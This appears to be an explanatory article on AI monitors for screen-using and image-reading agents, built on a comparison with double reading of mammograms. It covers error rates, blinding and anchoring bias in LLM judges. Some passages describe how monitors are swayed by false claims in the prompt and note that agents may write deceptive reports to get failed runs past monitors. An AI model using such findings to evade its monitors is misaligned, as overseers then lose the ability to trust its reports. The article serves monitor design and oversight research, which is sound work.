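# Second-Reader Oversight for AI Outputs Grounded in Images

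## Second reading in clinics and in AI oversight

A second reader is a person or machine that checks, or independently repeats, a first reading of an image. Medicine has relied on second readers for decades, especially in breast cancer screening. Many countries use double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same X-rays and a stated rule combines their decisions. Similarly, AI models now transcribe scanned documents and operate computers by looking at the screen, and developers add another model to check the result. A second reader that is itself an AI system is a *monitor*, also called a judge or a verifier in research papers.

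### Reading a mammogram once or twice

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms to find cancers early, when treatment works better. In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from age 50 up to their 71st birthday, and a mammographer takes two pictures of each breast. The NHS document *Breast screening pathway requirements* requires double reading of every examination. Most women then get a letter with a normal result. A small proportion get an appointment at an assessment clinic, where staff examine them, take more images and may take a tissue sample with a needle.

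Calling a woman back for these tests is *recall*. It is a decision to look further, well short of a diagnosis, and most of the women whom programmes recall turn out not to have cancer. (Machine-learning papers use "recall" for a statistic that clinicians call sensitivity. Here the word always means the call back.)

A reader can make a mistake by recalling a healthy woman, who then goes through needless worry and tests, or by passing a cancer as normal. Cancers that come to light between screening appointments are called *interval cancers*. Programmes count them because they are the closest thing to a record of what readers missed. The record is imperfect because some tumours grow between appointments and were never visible on the earlier images, so English screening services review the old mammograms whenever an interval cancer appears.

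In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram alone. Solveig Hofvind, who heads Norway's screening programme, and the American radiologist Christoph Lee called this a "single-reader paradigm" in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*. Double reading is standard in many European systems (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* recommends it over single reading, but only conditionally and on evidence of moderate certainty. American radiologists recall close to 10–12% of women per round, while organised European programmes generally aim for 3–7%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The two systems differ in many ways besides the number of readers, so this gap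 does not measure the effect of a second reader.

"Double reading" covers several procedures. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German workflow, in which two radiologists read independently and, if either finds a case suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* describes three ways to resolve a disagreement in Dutch practice: the second reader can look again, knowing the first reader's decision; the two can talk until they agree; or an independent third reader can take the case. English services send disagreements to *arbitration*, which Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) describes as a ruling by one experienced third reader or a small panel, depending on the service.

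*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that programmes also vary in how much they tell the second reader in routine care. In a *blinded reading*, the second reader decides without seeing the first reader's conclusion.

### Agents that use a screen, and their monitors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. For example, it can answer a question about a photographed receipt. A screen-using agent runs a VLM in a loop. Software sends the model a screenshot, the model picks an action such as clicking or typing, and the software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Microsoft's Copilot Studio documentation describes such an agent, which uses a virtual mouse and keyboard and so can operate programs that other software can't connect to directly.

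A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including its screenshots, actions and any reasoning. This reasoning, called the *reasoning trace*, is the text that the model writes while working towards an answer.

A monitor receives the user's instruction and some or all of the trajectory, and returns a judgement. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give this judgement three parts: a process score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent carried out the steps, a yes-or-no outcome, and a report that locates the failures. An agent can get a full process score and still fail on outcome, for example if it finds the right product but a login wall prevents it from getting the product for the user. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) allow their monitor three verdicts: success, fail, and abstain, which is for runs where the evidence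 is inconclusive.

Both of these monitors check a run after it ends. Others check each action before it is executed. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) test monitors that receive the instruction, the current screen and one proposed action, and must label the action allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Some of the proposed actions were generated by having a model invent a new task. They withhold that task from the monitor because they think it should judge the action against what the user asked for. DeAction, the monitor in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), also checks actions in advance, without the agent's reasoning trace. When it flags an action, it sends feedback and the agent revises the action. Checking each action in advance can prevent harm, which checking a finished run cannot, but the monitor has much less evidence and no consequences to inspect.

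### Measuring a reader

Sossavi and colleagues estimate that 10,000 screening examinations include about 50 cancers at a typical European rate of disease. Suppose a reader recalls 40 of the 50 women with cancer and 400 of the 9,950 healthy women.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that the reader recalls: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall: 9,550 of 9,950, or 96%.
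- *Positive predictive value* is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 40 of 440, or 9%.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of sensitivity and specificity: here 88%.
- *Cohen's kappa* compares two readers, and is their agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be: if they agree on 94 cases in 100 and chance alone would give 82, kappa is (94 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.67.

Balanced accuracy is worth reporting because plain accuracy is nearly useless when what the reader is looking for is rare. A reader who recalled none of these women would be right about 99.5% of them but would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

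Positive predictive value depends on the population as much as on the reader. If cancer were ten times as common among the women in the example, and the reader's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of the recalled women would have cancer instead of one in eleven. This matters for any comparison with AI agents, because their runs may fail far more often than screened women have cancer.

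Sensitivity depends on which cancers are counted. *Performance Measures for 3,603,832 Screening Mammography Examinations from 1996 to 2006*, from the US National Cancer Institute's Applied Research Program, counts cancers that a tissue diagnosis confirms within a year of the examination and before the next one. A study that follows women for three years will include cancers that the one-year window leaves out, so the same reader will usually appear less sensitive.

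Kappa needs the most care because it depends on how often readers recall women as well as how often they agree. The chance agreement of 82 in the example assumes that each reader recalls 10 women in 100, so by chance they would both recall 1 and both pass 81. If each reader had recalled half of the women, chance agreement would be 50, and the same 94 agreements would raise kappa to 0.88. For this reason, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, consider kappa inappropriate for screening, where recalls are rare, and for comparing groups with different recall rates. Kappa is still a common measure of agreement between monitors and human judges, so results from different sets of agent runs are hard to compare.

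### Two meanings of "false positive"

In screening papers, a positive reading means that the reader suspects cancer, so a false positive is a healthy woman recalled unnecessarily. Papers on agent verifiers usually treat success as the positive result. Sun and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a failed run that the monitor accepts, as do Rosset and colleagues. The same term therefore refers to the error that looks harmless in screening and the dangerous error in agent verification.

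| What the second reader does | Screening papers | Agent-verifier papers | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a cancer or a failed run through | False negative | False positive | Miss |
| Flags a healthy woman or a correct run | False positive | False negative | False alarm |

The same reversal applies to the other measures. If a verifier paper reports a false positive rate of 10%, the monitor passed 10 of every 100 failed runs, so its clinical sensitivity to failure is 90%. The share of successful runs that a monitor accepts is its specificity, even if the paper uses another name. Agent researchers do not all use these terms the same way. *E-valuator* (2025) defines the "false alarm rate" as the probability of flagging a successful run as unsuccessful, which matches usage in radiology.

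### One invoice and four design choices

Suppose a company asks an agent to read a scanned invoice and enter the amount due in a payment form. The page shows a subtotal of 1,240.00, tax of 248.00 and a total of 1,488.00. The agent, which is the first reader here, mistakes the subtotal for the total. It enters 1,240.00, which is 248.00 too low, saves the form, and reports that the invoice total is 1,240.00 and that the form is complete. Microsoft promotes its agents for moving data from invoices into accounting systems, and *ExtractBench* (2026) lists confusing similar amounts among the common failures in extracting data from documents.

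Whether a second reader catches the error depends first on what evidence it receives. The agent reports the same number it entered, and both a screenshot of the saved form and the record in the accounting database match that number. Only the scan shows 1,488.00. Sun and colleagues separate *attested* evidence, an observation of the actual state such as a file read or a screenshot taken after the action, from *asserted* evidence, which is what the agent claims or intended. The distinction helps if one also asks what the evidence attests to, because the saved form shows what the agent entered but not what the supplier charged. To check the charge, the monitor needs the *raw image*, meaning the original pixels the agent received rather than a caption or the agent's own description. Existing monitors differ considerably in their inputs. In Rosset and colleagues' comparison, one earlier system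 receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions, while another receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but no final answer.

The designer must also decide when the second reader sees the first reader's conclusion. A monitor can read the total off the scan before it receives the agent's figure, as in a blinded clinical reading, or it can receive the scan along with the question of whether the total is 1,240.00. That question can mislead the monitor, because 1,240.00 appears on the page two lines above the total, and a reader looking for that number will find it. As a compromise, the monitor can commit to an answer, then see the agent's figure and revise if it has grounds to. Blinding is only possible if the monitor has the scan, because otherwise it has only the agent's conclusion to read.

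The value of a second reading also depends on how different the two readers are. A second copy of the same model may pick the same wrong line for the same reason, in which case its agreement is little evidence that the line is correct. A model from another developer might make different mistakes. A clerk with the invoice in hand probably would, but would cost more per invoice.

Finally, someone or something must settle disagreements. If the monitor reads 1,488.00 and the agent reads 1,240.00, a fixed rule could block every payment on which the two differ, a third model could decide, or the case could go to a person. Each option changes the balance between misses and false alarms. Evidence again matters for each, because an arbiter who receives the two numbers without the scan can only guess which reader to believe.

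The clinical comparison fits this example fairly well because the agent made an honest mistake, but it fits less well in general because agents and radiologists work differently. A radiologist reads images that someone else took, and the second reader sees the same images. An agent produces much of its own record, since it chooses which pages to open, and therefore which screenshots exist, and writes the account of what it did. Developers also use monitors' verdicts to select training data and as rewards in reinforcement learning, so training can strengthen whatever behaviour got a bad run past the monitor. An agent's report may therefore be deceptive as well as mistaken, whereas a radiologist has no comparable incentive to get a wrong reading past a colleague.

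## What a second reading catches and what it costs

The simplest way to measure a second reader's effect is to count the cancers found and false alarms raised beyond those of the first reader. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports these counts for 99,013 consecutive digital mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each examination, the second blinded to the first reading. The programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, without arbitration, so the counts show the second reader's full effect.

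| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 21.0% | 13.4% | 19.7% |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of false alarms by 23%. The second reader's recalls led to a cancer 13% of the time, against 21% for the first reader, a statistically significant difference. Coolen and colleagues call the positive predictive values of single and double reading comparable, since the drop from 21.0% to 19.7% was not significant, but the figure for double reading combines the second reader's 612 recalls with a much larger number from the first. The second reader's lower rate doesn't mean that the second radiologists were less skilled, because the first reader had already recalled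 the women with obvious cancers, and the second could add only women whom a trained radiologist had just passed as normal.

Finding each additional cancer took about 1,200 second readings. The European Commission's guideline panel puts the average time for reading one digital mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds, so each additional cancer took 11 to 16 hours of reading. That reading time is a small part of the cost of screening. Coolen and colleagues put the total at €66 per examination in 2014, less than a tenth of which went to the radiologists, and they expect that dropping the second reader would save little. Of the women added by the second reader, 31% needed a biopsy, compared with 40% of those recalled by the first reader.

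One weakness of this design is that the first readers knew a colleague would read after them. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently without a second reader, so the first column of the table may not describe a programme that used only single reading.

English services do arbitrate disagreements, and their results look different. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), by a team led by Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 centres in the CO-OPS trial. The first reader recalled 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader recalled 6.19%. After arbitration, the programme recalled 4.08%. Double reading therefore led to about 5,400 fewer recalls than the first reader alone would have made. It also found more cancers, since the second reader alone had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055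 that the programme detected. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of arbitration, because women whom the arbiters decide not to recall get no biopsy, and any cancers they have are missing from the 7,055.

### Whether the additional cancers matter

The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be less advanced. In the English data, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across rather than 16.7 mm, had reached fewer lymph nodes and were more likely to be low grade, meaning the cells looked closer to normal. In the Dutch study, 59% of the invasive cancers that the second reader added were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's, but size and lymph node involvement did not differ significantly.

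*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a continuing debate over how to interpret this. Screening is meant to find small, low-grade tumours, but these are also the most likely to be *overdiagnosed*. An overdiagnosed tumour would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, so finding it exposes her to unnecessary surgery. The English team left the clinical significance of the additional cancers open, as Yee reported in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*.

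Nobody can tell whether a cancer found by the second reader would have harmed an individual woman, because doctors treat the cancers they find. Comparing groups of women can help, because if these extra cancers were nearly all harmless, finding them would hardly reduce the number of interval cancers. The European panel estimated that per 100,000 mammograms double reading finds 37 more cancers and leaves 48 fewer interval cancers, which suggests that at least some of the extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms. The two numbers come from different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid. The panel found no estimate of the effect on deaths from breast cancer.

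Even the interval cancer evidence needs care, because some studies compare double reading with a hypothetical single reading of the same women. For example, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso et al., 2016), a study of 28,636 women in Spain, reports 148 detected cancers and 16 interval cancers under double reading, and 137 and 27 under single reading. Both pairs add up to 164, which is what one would get by making the disputed assumption that each of the 11 cancers found only through double reading would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen.

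The European evidence on false alarms is inconsistent. In three studies of test accuracy, double reading had a sensitivity of 83%, against 75% for single reading, and a slightly better specificity, 96% against 95%. But four studies that counted recalls found 482 more per 100,000 mammograms with double reading, with a confidence interval from 60 fewer to 1,085 more. The panel rated the certainty of both results as low. All of these studies used consensus or arbitration, as did the Spanish programme, where recalls rose slightly, from 4.6% to 4.8%. So arbitration does not guarantee the fall in recalls seen in England.

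Of the 20 panel members who could vote, 10 called the benefits of double reading small and 9 called them moderate. Fifteen thought the balance of effects probably favoured double reading. The panel said it could not make a strong recommendation because only one of the studies used digital mammography. It also noted that a second reading helps more when readers have little experience, and that it increases recalls and false alarms when both readers each read 5,000 or more mammograms a year.

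### Double reading of other images

Screening is unusual because nearly all the images are normal and the reader gives a yes-or-no answer. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies of double reading in ordinary clinical work, where the first reader writes a report on a patient who is often known to be ill or injured. The rate of significant discrepancies between the readers ranged from 0.4% to 22%.

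Much of that range comes from differences between kinds of case. Specialists in brain imaging re-read 1,081 emergency head CT scans and found 4 clinically significant errors. A children's hospital that re-read 773 examinations referred from other hospitals had major disagreements with the original reading in 22% of them. Scans of accident victims are particularly hard to read because there are hundreds of images and little time. In one French study of 105 patients with multiple injuries, the first reading missed 280 of 765 lesions, though only 31 of those missed were major. Another French team re-read the scans of 177 patients and found missed injuries in 85 of them. The second reader also missed injuries in 14 patients.

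Discrepancies, even when they are real errors, do not always matter to the patient. In an American study of 512 abdominal and pelvic scans after trauma, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but the disagreement changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. The first reader may also have been right, but many studies treat the second reader's opinion as the truth and count every disagreement as the first reader's mistake. Geijer and Geijer warn that this may inflate the error rates.

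Studies that checked readings against independent evidence of disease mostly show the same trade-off as the Dutch mammograms. In magnetic resonance imaging of the breast, a second reader raised sensitivity from 80% to 91% and lowered specificity from 88% to 81%. For lung cancer on chest X-rays, sensitivity rose from 33% to 46% and specificity fell from 92% to 87%. Double reading also adds considerable work when the images take longer to read than a mammogram. Geijer and Geijer cite a Norwegian survey in which departments double read a third of their examinations and spent an estimated 20–25% of all working hours on it. They suggest keeping double reading for high-risk types of examination.

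### Combining two readers' decisions

Some algebra explains why sensitivity and false alarms rise together. If one reader catches a share *s₁* of the errors and another catches a share *s₂*, they miss 1 − *s₁* and 1 − *s₂* respectively. We assume for now that their misses are independent, meaning that the second reader is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first reader missed. The share of errors that both miss is then (1 − *s₁*)(1 − *s₂*).

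- If a flag from *either* reader is enough, an error gets through only when both miss it, and sensitivity is 1 − (1 − *s₁*)(1 − *s₂*).
- If a flag needs *both* readers, sensitivity is *s₁s₂*.

The same formulas apply to false alarms. If the readers wrongly flag shares *f₁* and *f₂* of the correct cases, the "either" rule flags 1 − (1 − *f₁*)(1 − *f₂*) of them and the "both" rule flags *f₁f₂*. Two readers who each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct cases would together catch 96% of errors and wrongly flag 9.75% of correct cases under the "either" rule. Under the "both" rule, they would catch 64% and wrongly flag 0.25%.

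The gain from adding a second reader under the "either" rule is (1 − *s₁*)*s₂*, the share the first reader misses times the share the second catches. This gain shrinks as the first reader improves, which fits the European panel's remark about experienced readers.

Independence rarely holds, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Suppose every reader catches the easy half of the errors and 60% of the hard half. Each reader still has a sensitivity of 80%. Under the "either" rule, the pair catches all the easy errors and 84% of the hard ones, or 92% overall, instead of the 96% that independence would give. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) model screening this way in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*. In their model, each reader's chance of flagging a mammogram depends on the reader and on the difficulty of the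 case, and they apply the "either" formula to each case before averaging.

For two equally good readers the correction is short. If *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions on real errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always agree), then:

- the "either" rule has sensitivity *s* + (1 − *ρ*)*s*(1 − *s*);
- the "both" rule has sensitivity *s* − (1 − *ρ*)*s*(1 − *s*).

A correlation of 0.5 halves the gain, so the pair with 80% sensitivity each would reach 88% instead of 96%. At a correlation of 1, the second reader adds nothing. The same formulas hold for false alarms, with *f* in place of *s* and the correlation between the readers' decisions on correct cases in place of *ρ*. With correlated readers, the "either" rule therefore catches fewer errors but also raises fewer false alarms. The "both" rule catches more errors but loses much of its protection against false alarms.

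Quinn and colleagues published counts that let us test the formulas on real readers. They used only the blinded readings in the CO-OPS data, so the second reader could not have copied the first. The table covers women who had attended screening before.

| | Women with cancer (5,577) | Women without cancer (309,818) |
|---|---|---|
| First reader flags | 2,775 | 9,533 |
| Second reader flags | 2,902 | 8,486 |
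| Either flags, if independent | 4,233 | 17,758 |
| Either flags, observed | 3,113 | 13,095 |
| Both flag, if independent | 1,444 | 261 |
| Both flag, observed | 2,564 | 4,924 |

(The paper prints 4,492 in the last cell, but its row and column totals require 4,924.)

The second reading caught 338 more cancers, compared with the 1,458 expected if the two readers had judged independently. They also both flagged 19 times as many healthy women as independence would predict. The correlation between the readers is about 0.8 for women with cancer and 0.5 for women without. The 0.8 probably overstates how much human errors are correlated, because about half of the 5,577 cancers were found only after the screen in question, and some of those may not have been visible to any reader.

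Gommers and colleagues counted only cancers found at the screen or before the next one. In three countries, they found that pairs of readers caught more cancers than single readers, but fewer than they would have if their errors were independent. In England, average sensitivity was 78.2% for single readers and 83.0% for pairs, while independence would have given about 95%. False alarms rose from 4.1% to 5.5%, rather than to the expected 8% or so. Pairs in Norway came closer to independence, with a sensitivity of 81.6%, compared with 70.2% for single readers and a predicted 91% for pairs.

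### When errors are rare

Unlike a radiologist, an agent that reads invoices gives an answer on its first reading without flagging anything. The monitor is the first to flag a problem, so going from one reader to two in the clinic corresponds to going from one monitor to two.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of which are wrong, and each monitor catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. The 1% error rate is close to the rate of cancer among screened women.

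| Arrangement | Errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Correct outputs flagged per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80 | 495 | 6.2 |
| Either of two, independent | 96 | 965 | 10.1 |
| Either of two, correlation 0.5 | 88 | 730 | 8.3 |
| Both of two, independent | 64 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Both of two, correlation 0.5 | 72 | 260 | 3.6 |

With one monitor, six in seven flagged outputs are correct. Adding a second monitor under the "either" rule catches 16 more errors if the two are independent, and flags another 470 correct outputs. That is 29 false alarms for each additional error caught, nearly five times the first monitor's rate. With a correlation of 0.5, the additional errors caught and the additional false alarms both halve, so the ratio stays at 29. On these figures, the second monitor is worth adding only if missing an error is worse than making 29 needless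 checks, before counting the cost of running the monitor. A wrong payment of several thousand euros might easily meet that condition, but a misspelt street name in an address would not.

If the monitors are independent, the "both" rule raises only 25 false alarms in 9,900 correct outputs. With a correlation of 0.5, about what Quinn and colleagues' counts imply for healthy women, it raises 260. A developer who measured each monitor separately and multiplied the two rates would then underestimate the number of false alarms tenfold.

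Like positive predictive value, these ratios depend on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, a single monitor flags *f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*) correct outputs for each error it catches. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an estimate that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of everyday reports. At an error rate of 4%, the same monitor would flag 1.5 correct outputs per error caught. If the agent improved until only one output in a thousand was wrong, the monitor would flag 62 correct outputs per error caught.

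## Whether the second reader should see the first reader's conclusion

In Quinn and colleagues' counts, neither reader could see the other's decision, so their shared errors came from images that misled both. A second reader who can see the first decision may also copy it. Cooper and colleagues call this *alliterative error*, a term from a 1967 monograph on mistakes in radiology.

Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second used to be difficult. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study from the last years of film, describes full blinding as too complex for daily practice and predicts that digital systems will make it routine. Screening programmes can now choose whether to hide the first opinion, and English and Dutch researchers have compared the two approaches.

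### Blinding in English and Dutch screening

Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, all of which arbitrated every disagreement. The screening software can replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", and it did so for 34% of the women.

When the first reader recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible, and 69.8% of the time if it was hidden. When the first reader passed her as normal, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time either way. These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, reader and centre. So second readers seem to have copied recalls but not passes. This may be because first readers pass about 95% of women, so a colleague learns little from a pass, while a recall suggests there is something to find.

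| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Recalled by first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Recalled by second reader | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

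With blinding, the programme recalled fewer women, and a larger share of those recalled had cancer. The differences in cancers found and in sensitivity were not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues attribute the extra recalls without blinding to cases that skipped arbitration. If the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall, the two agree, so at most centres no arbiter looks at the case. Among women whom the first reader recalled, the second reader disagreed about 39% of the time when blinded and 33% when not. If blinding caused the whole difference, some 2,200 women whose images were read without blinding missed a third opinion that might have spared them a recall.

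The first reader's row is a reason for caution, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though they had no earlier decision to see. The difference for first readers was more than half the size of the difference for second readers. Perhaps centres that used blinding had more experienced readers, or first readers behaved differently when they knew a colleague would see their opinion. Blinding was also associated with fewer recalls within six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation. But the readers there chose whether to use blinding, so this comparison was not randomised either.

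The Dutch comparison has a stronger design. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) covers 87,487 mammograms from a region that alternated between blinded and unblinded reading every month. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Sensitivity was 83.1% with blinding and 75.5% without it. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to 0.9 more cancers found at screening, 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls. The increase in cancers found at screening was not significant, but the increases in sensitivity and recalls were. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues found in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* that blinded reading also led to more needle biopsies.

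Blinding was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. The rule for disagreements explains most of this difference. Under the Dutch rule, one reader's flag was enough for a recall, so copying the first reader's flag had no effect. The second reader could change the result only by flagging a woman the first had passed, and blinding seems to have made second readers more willing to do that. In England, the same flag would have gone to an arbiter, who might have overruled it.

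The Dutch team asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements retrospectively. According to Cooper and colleagues, the recall rate would then have been 2.2% and sensitivity 76% with blinding, compared with 2.3% and 73% without it. So simulated arbitration removed the extra recalls from blinding and much of the extra sensitivity.

The Dutch result implies that second readers deferred to the first reader when that reader had passed an image, but the English data show no sign of this. Dutch second readers may have hesitated more to overrule a colleague because their flag alone would send a woman for tests, but neither study measured readers' reasons.

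### Monitors that see an earlier verdict

Language models also give weight to earlier verdicts, even when these carry no information. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt. The researchers had drawn this score at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The average score from Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by 0.7, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

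They also used messages from a compliance system, which people had sorted into three classes. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, and 11.3% when it saw the wrong one. In a separate set, GPT-4.1 classified 167 messages correctly without a label, and it changed 17 of these to a wrong label when the researchers supplied one. The halved correction rate is the more worrying result for anyone who wants a second reader, since correcting the first reader's errors is the purpose of having one. (The prompts with labels also mentioned an earlier attempt, so the label may not explain the whole effect.)

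Someone else's conclusion can sway a monitor even when the monitor can investigate for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four monitors that could query databases, inspect files and run code. Each monitor judged a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a sentence in the prompt falsely claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. When the first verdict was correct, the false claim overturned it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the monitor and the type of task. A remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

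More investigation did not solve the problem. A panel of three models compared the runs with and without the claim and classified 67–75% of the two Claude monitors' harmful reversals as *over-trust*, meaning that the monitor investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then changed its verdict to match the expert's. The Claude monitors were somewhat more likely to reverse after longer investigations. The two open-weight monitors tended to reverse less often after longer investigations, and they more often stopped early or invented supporting evidence.

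In four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. This is mildly reassuring for agent monitoring, since an agent that has made a mistake will usually report success. The exception was a set of programming tasks, where false claims of success overturned more correct verdicts.

These experiments used text, code and databases, and the first reader's conclusion may influence the second reader more when they are judging images. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites work by Temkit on 12 models in which earlier judgements shifted later ones most when the model was uncertain about the item. A monitor reading a blurred scan is uncertain more often than one counting rows in a database.

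Telling the monitor to ignore earlier verdicts helps only sometimes. In Brown and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning reduced harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. They wrote it knowing what kind of claim the monitor would face, so a general warning would probably do worse. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning removed the loss of accuracy on the compliance messages but did not reduce the overall shift on a scoring task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the shift on that task. They recommend leaving irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt where the workflow allows it.

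### Ways to blind a monitor

Deleting an agent's final answer does not fully hide its conclusion from the monitor. In the invoice example, the agent's typing action and the screenshot of the completed form both contain the wrong figure of 1,240.00. The developer has to control both which evidence the monitor receives and the order in which it arrives.

This is fairly easy for a question with a definite answer, such as what the invoice total is. The monitor reads the scan first and records the amount and where it appears on the page. Ordinary software then compares that amount with the one in the form.

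Other tasks have no single answer that a monitor could write down in advance. If a user asks an agent to find a suitable hotel, the monitor can instead write a checklist of requirements before it sees what the agent did. An early version of Rosset and colleagues' monitor wrote and scored its checklist in one model call, and tended to choose criteria that the agent's run already met. They now generate the checklist from the task alone.

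Sun and colleagues do the opposite and let the monitor inspect the environment or recording first. The monitor can't tell from an instruction to save a note, for example, where the application stores notes, and a checklist written without that knowledge may send it to the wrong place. They limit the influence of what the monitor finds by requiring every mandatory item to follow from the instruction and using the context only to interpret the item and locate evidence. This seems sensible, because an agent's choice of folder should affect where the monitor looks but not what counts as success.

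*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether monitors judge better after writing down what they expect. The monitors used images and text to judge agents' runs in web browsers, on desktop computers and in a robot simulator. Without this step, they accepted too many failed runs, in some cases catching only half of the failures, and wrote reasoning that justified their mistakes. When the monitors first described a good run, given only the task and initial screenshots, detection of failures improved by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. This is the most relevant result here for monitors that read images, although it tests expectations about the task, and the monitor still sees everything the agent did before giving a verdict.

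A developer can also hide one monitor's verdict from another. For recorded runs, Sun and colleagues' system makes an initial judgement in a single model call and withholds it from the later, more thorough passes. It uses that judgement only if the later passes can't settle the case. On 1,019 runs labelled by people, the initial call gave 625 failure verdicts, of which 84% were correct. The later passes also found a failure in only 179 of those cases, and 93% of these verdicts were correct. Some of the improvement probably comes from selecting the most obvious failures, and all the passes used the same model, so they may share errors.

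### What blinding loses

The main argument against blinding is that the first reader may have noticed something the second would overlook. A trajectory can contain dozens of screenshots, and the decisive detail may be visible in only one.

Brown and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. The expert's supposed verdict always contradicted the monitor's, so it was right whenever the monitor had been wrong. In those cases, the monitor corrected itself 30% of the time. Only about a third of these corrections came from better investigation, such as running a check the monitor had skipped before. The warning that reduced harmful reversals to 5% also reduced helpful ones to 12%.

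In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, one monitor caught 80 errors and wrongly flagged 495 correct outputs. Suppose the monitor now learns that the agent considers each flagged output correct, and reverses its verdict at the rates above. It would withdraw about 149 false alarms but also about 14 of the 80 correct flags, avoiding roughly ten false alarms for each additional miss. Some users would accept that trade. The real rates may well differ, since an agent defending its own work has less authority than a domain expert. Requiring stronger grounds for a flag would achieve most of the same trade without showing the monitor the agent's conclusion. Only the minority of corrections that come from better investigation depend on seeing the first reading.

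The first reader may be able to tell the second where to look without sharing its conclusion. Brown and colleagues varied the wording of notes given to a monitor that had to identify types of error in failed runs. A note asserting that a certain error was present shifted the monitor's answers far more than one asking it to check for that error. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. For an invoice, the first reader could pass on "the amount is in the box at the bottom right" and withhold the number. However, the experiment measured how much the notes changed the monitor's answers, not whether requests to check helped it find real errors. The first reader may also have looked in the wrong place, so the second should still search the rest of the page.

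### Decide, record, reveal, revise

The compromise of committing to an answer before seeing the agent's has four steps:

1. The monitor examines the evidence and decides without the agent's conclusion.
2. Software records the decision and the evidence for it, where the monitor cannot change them.
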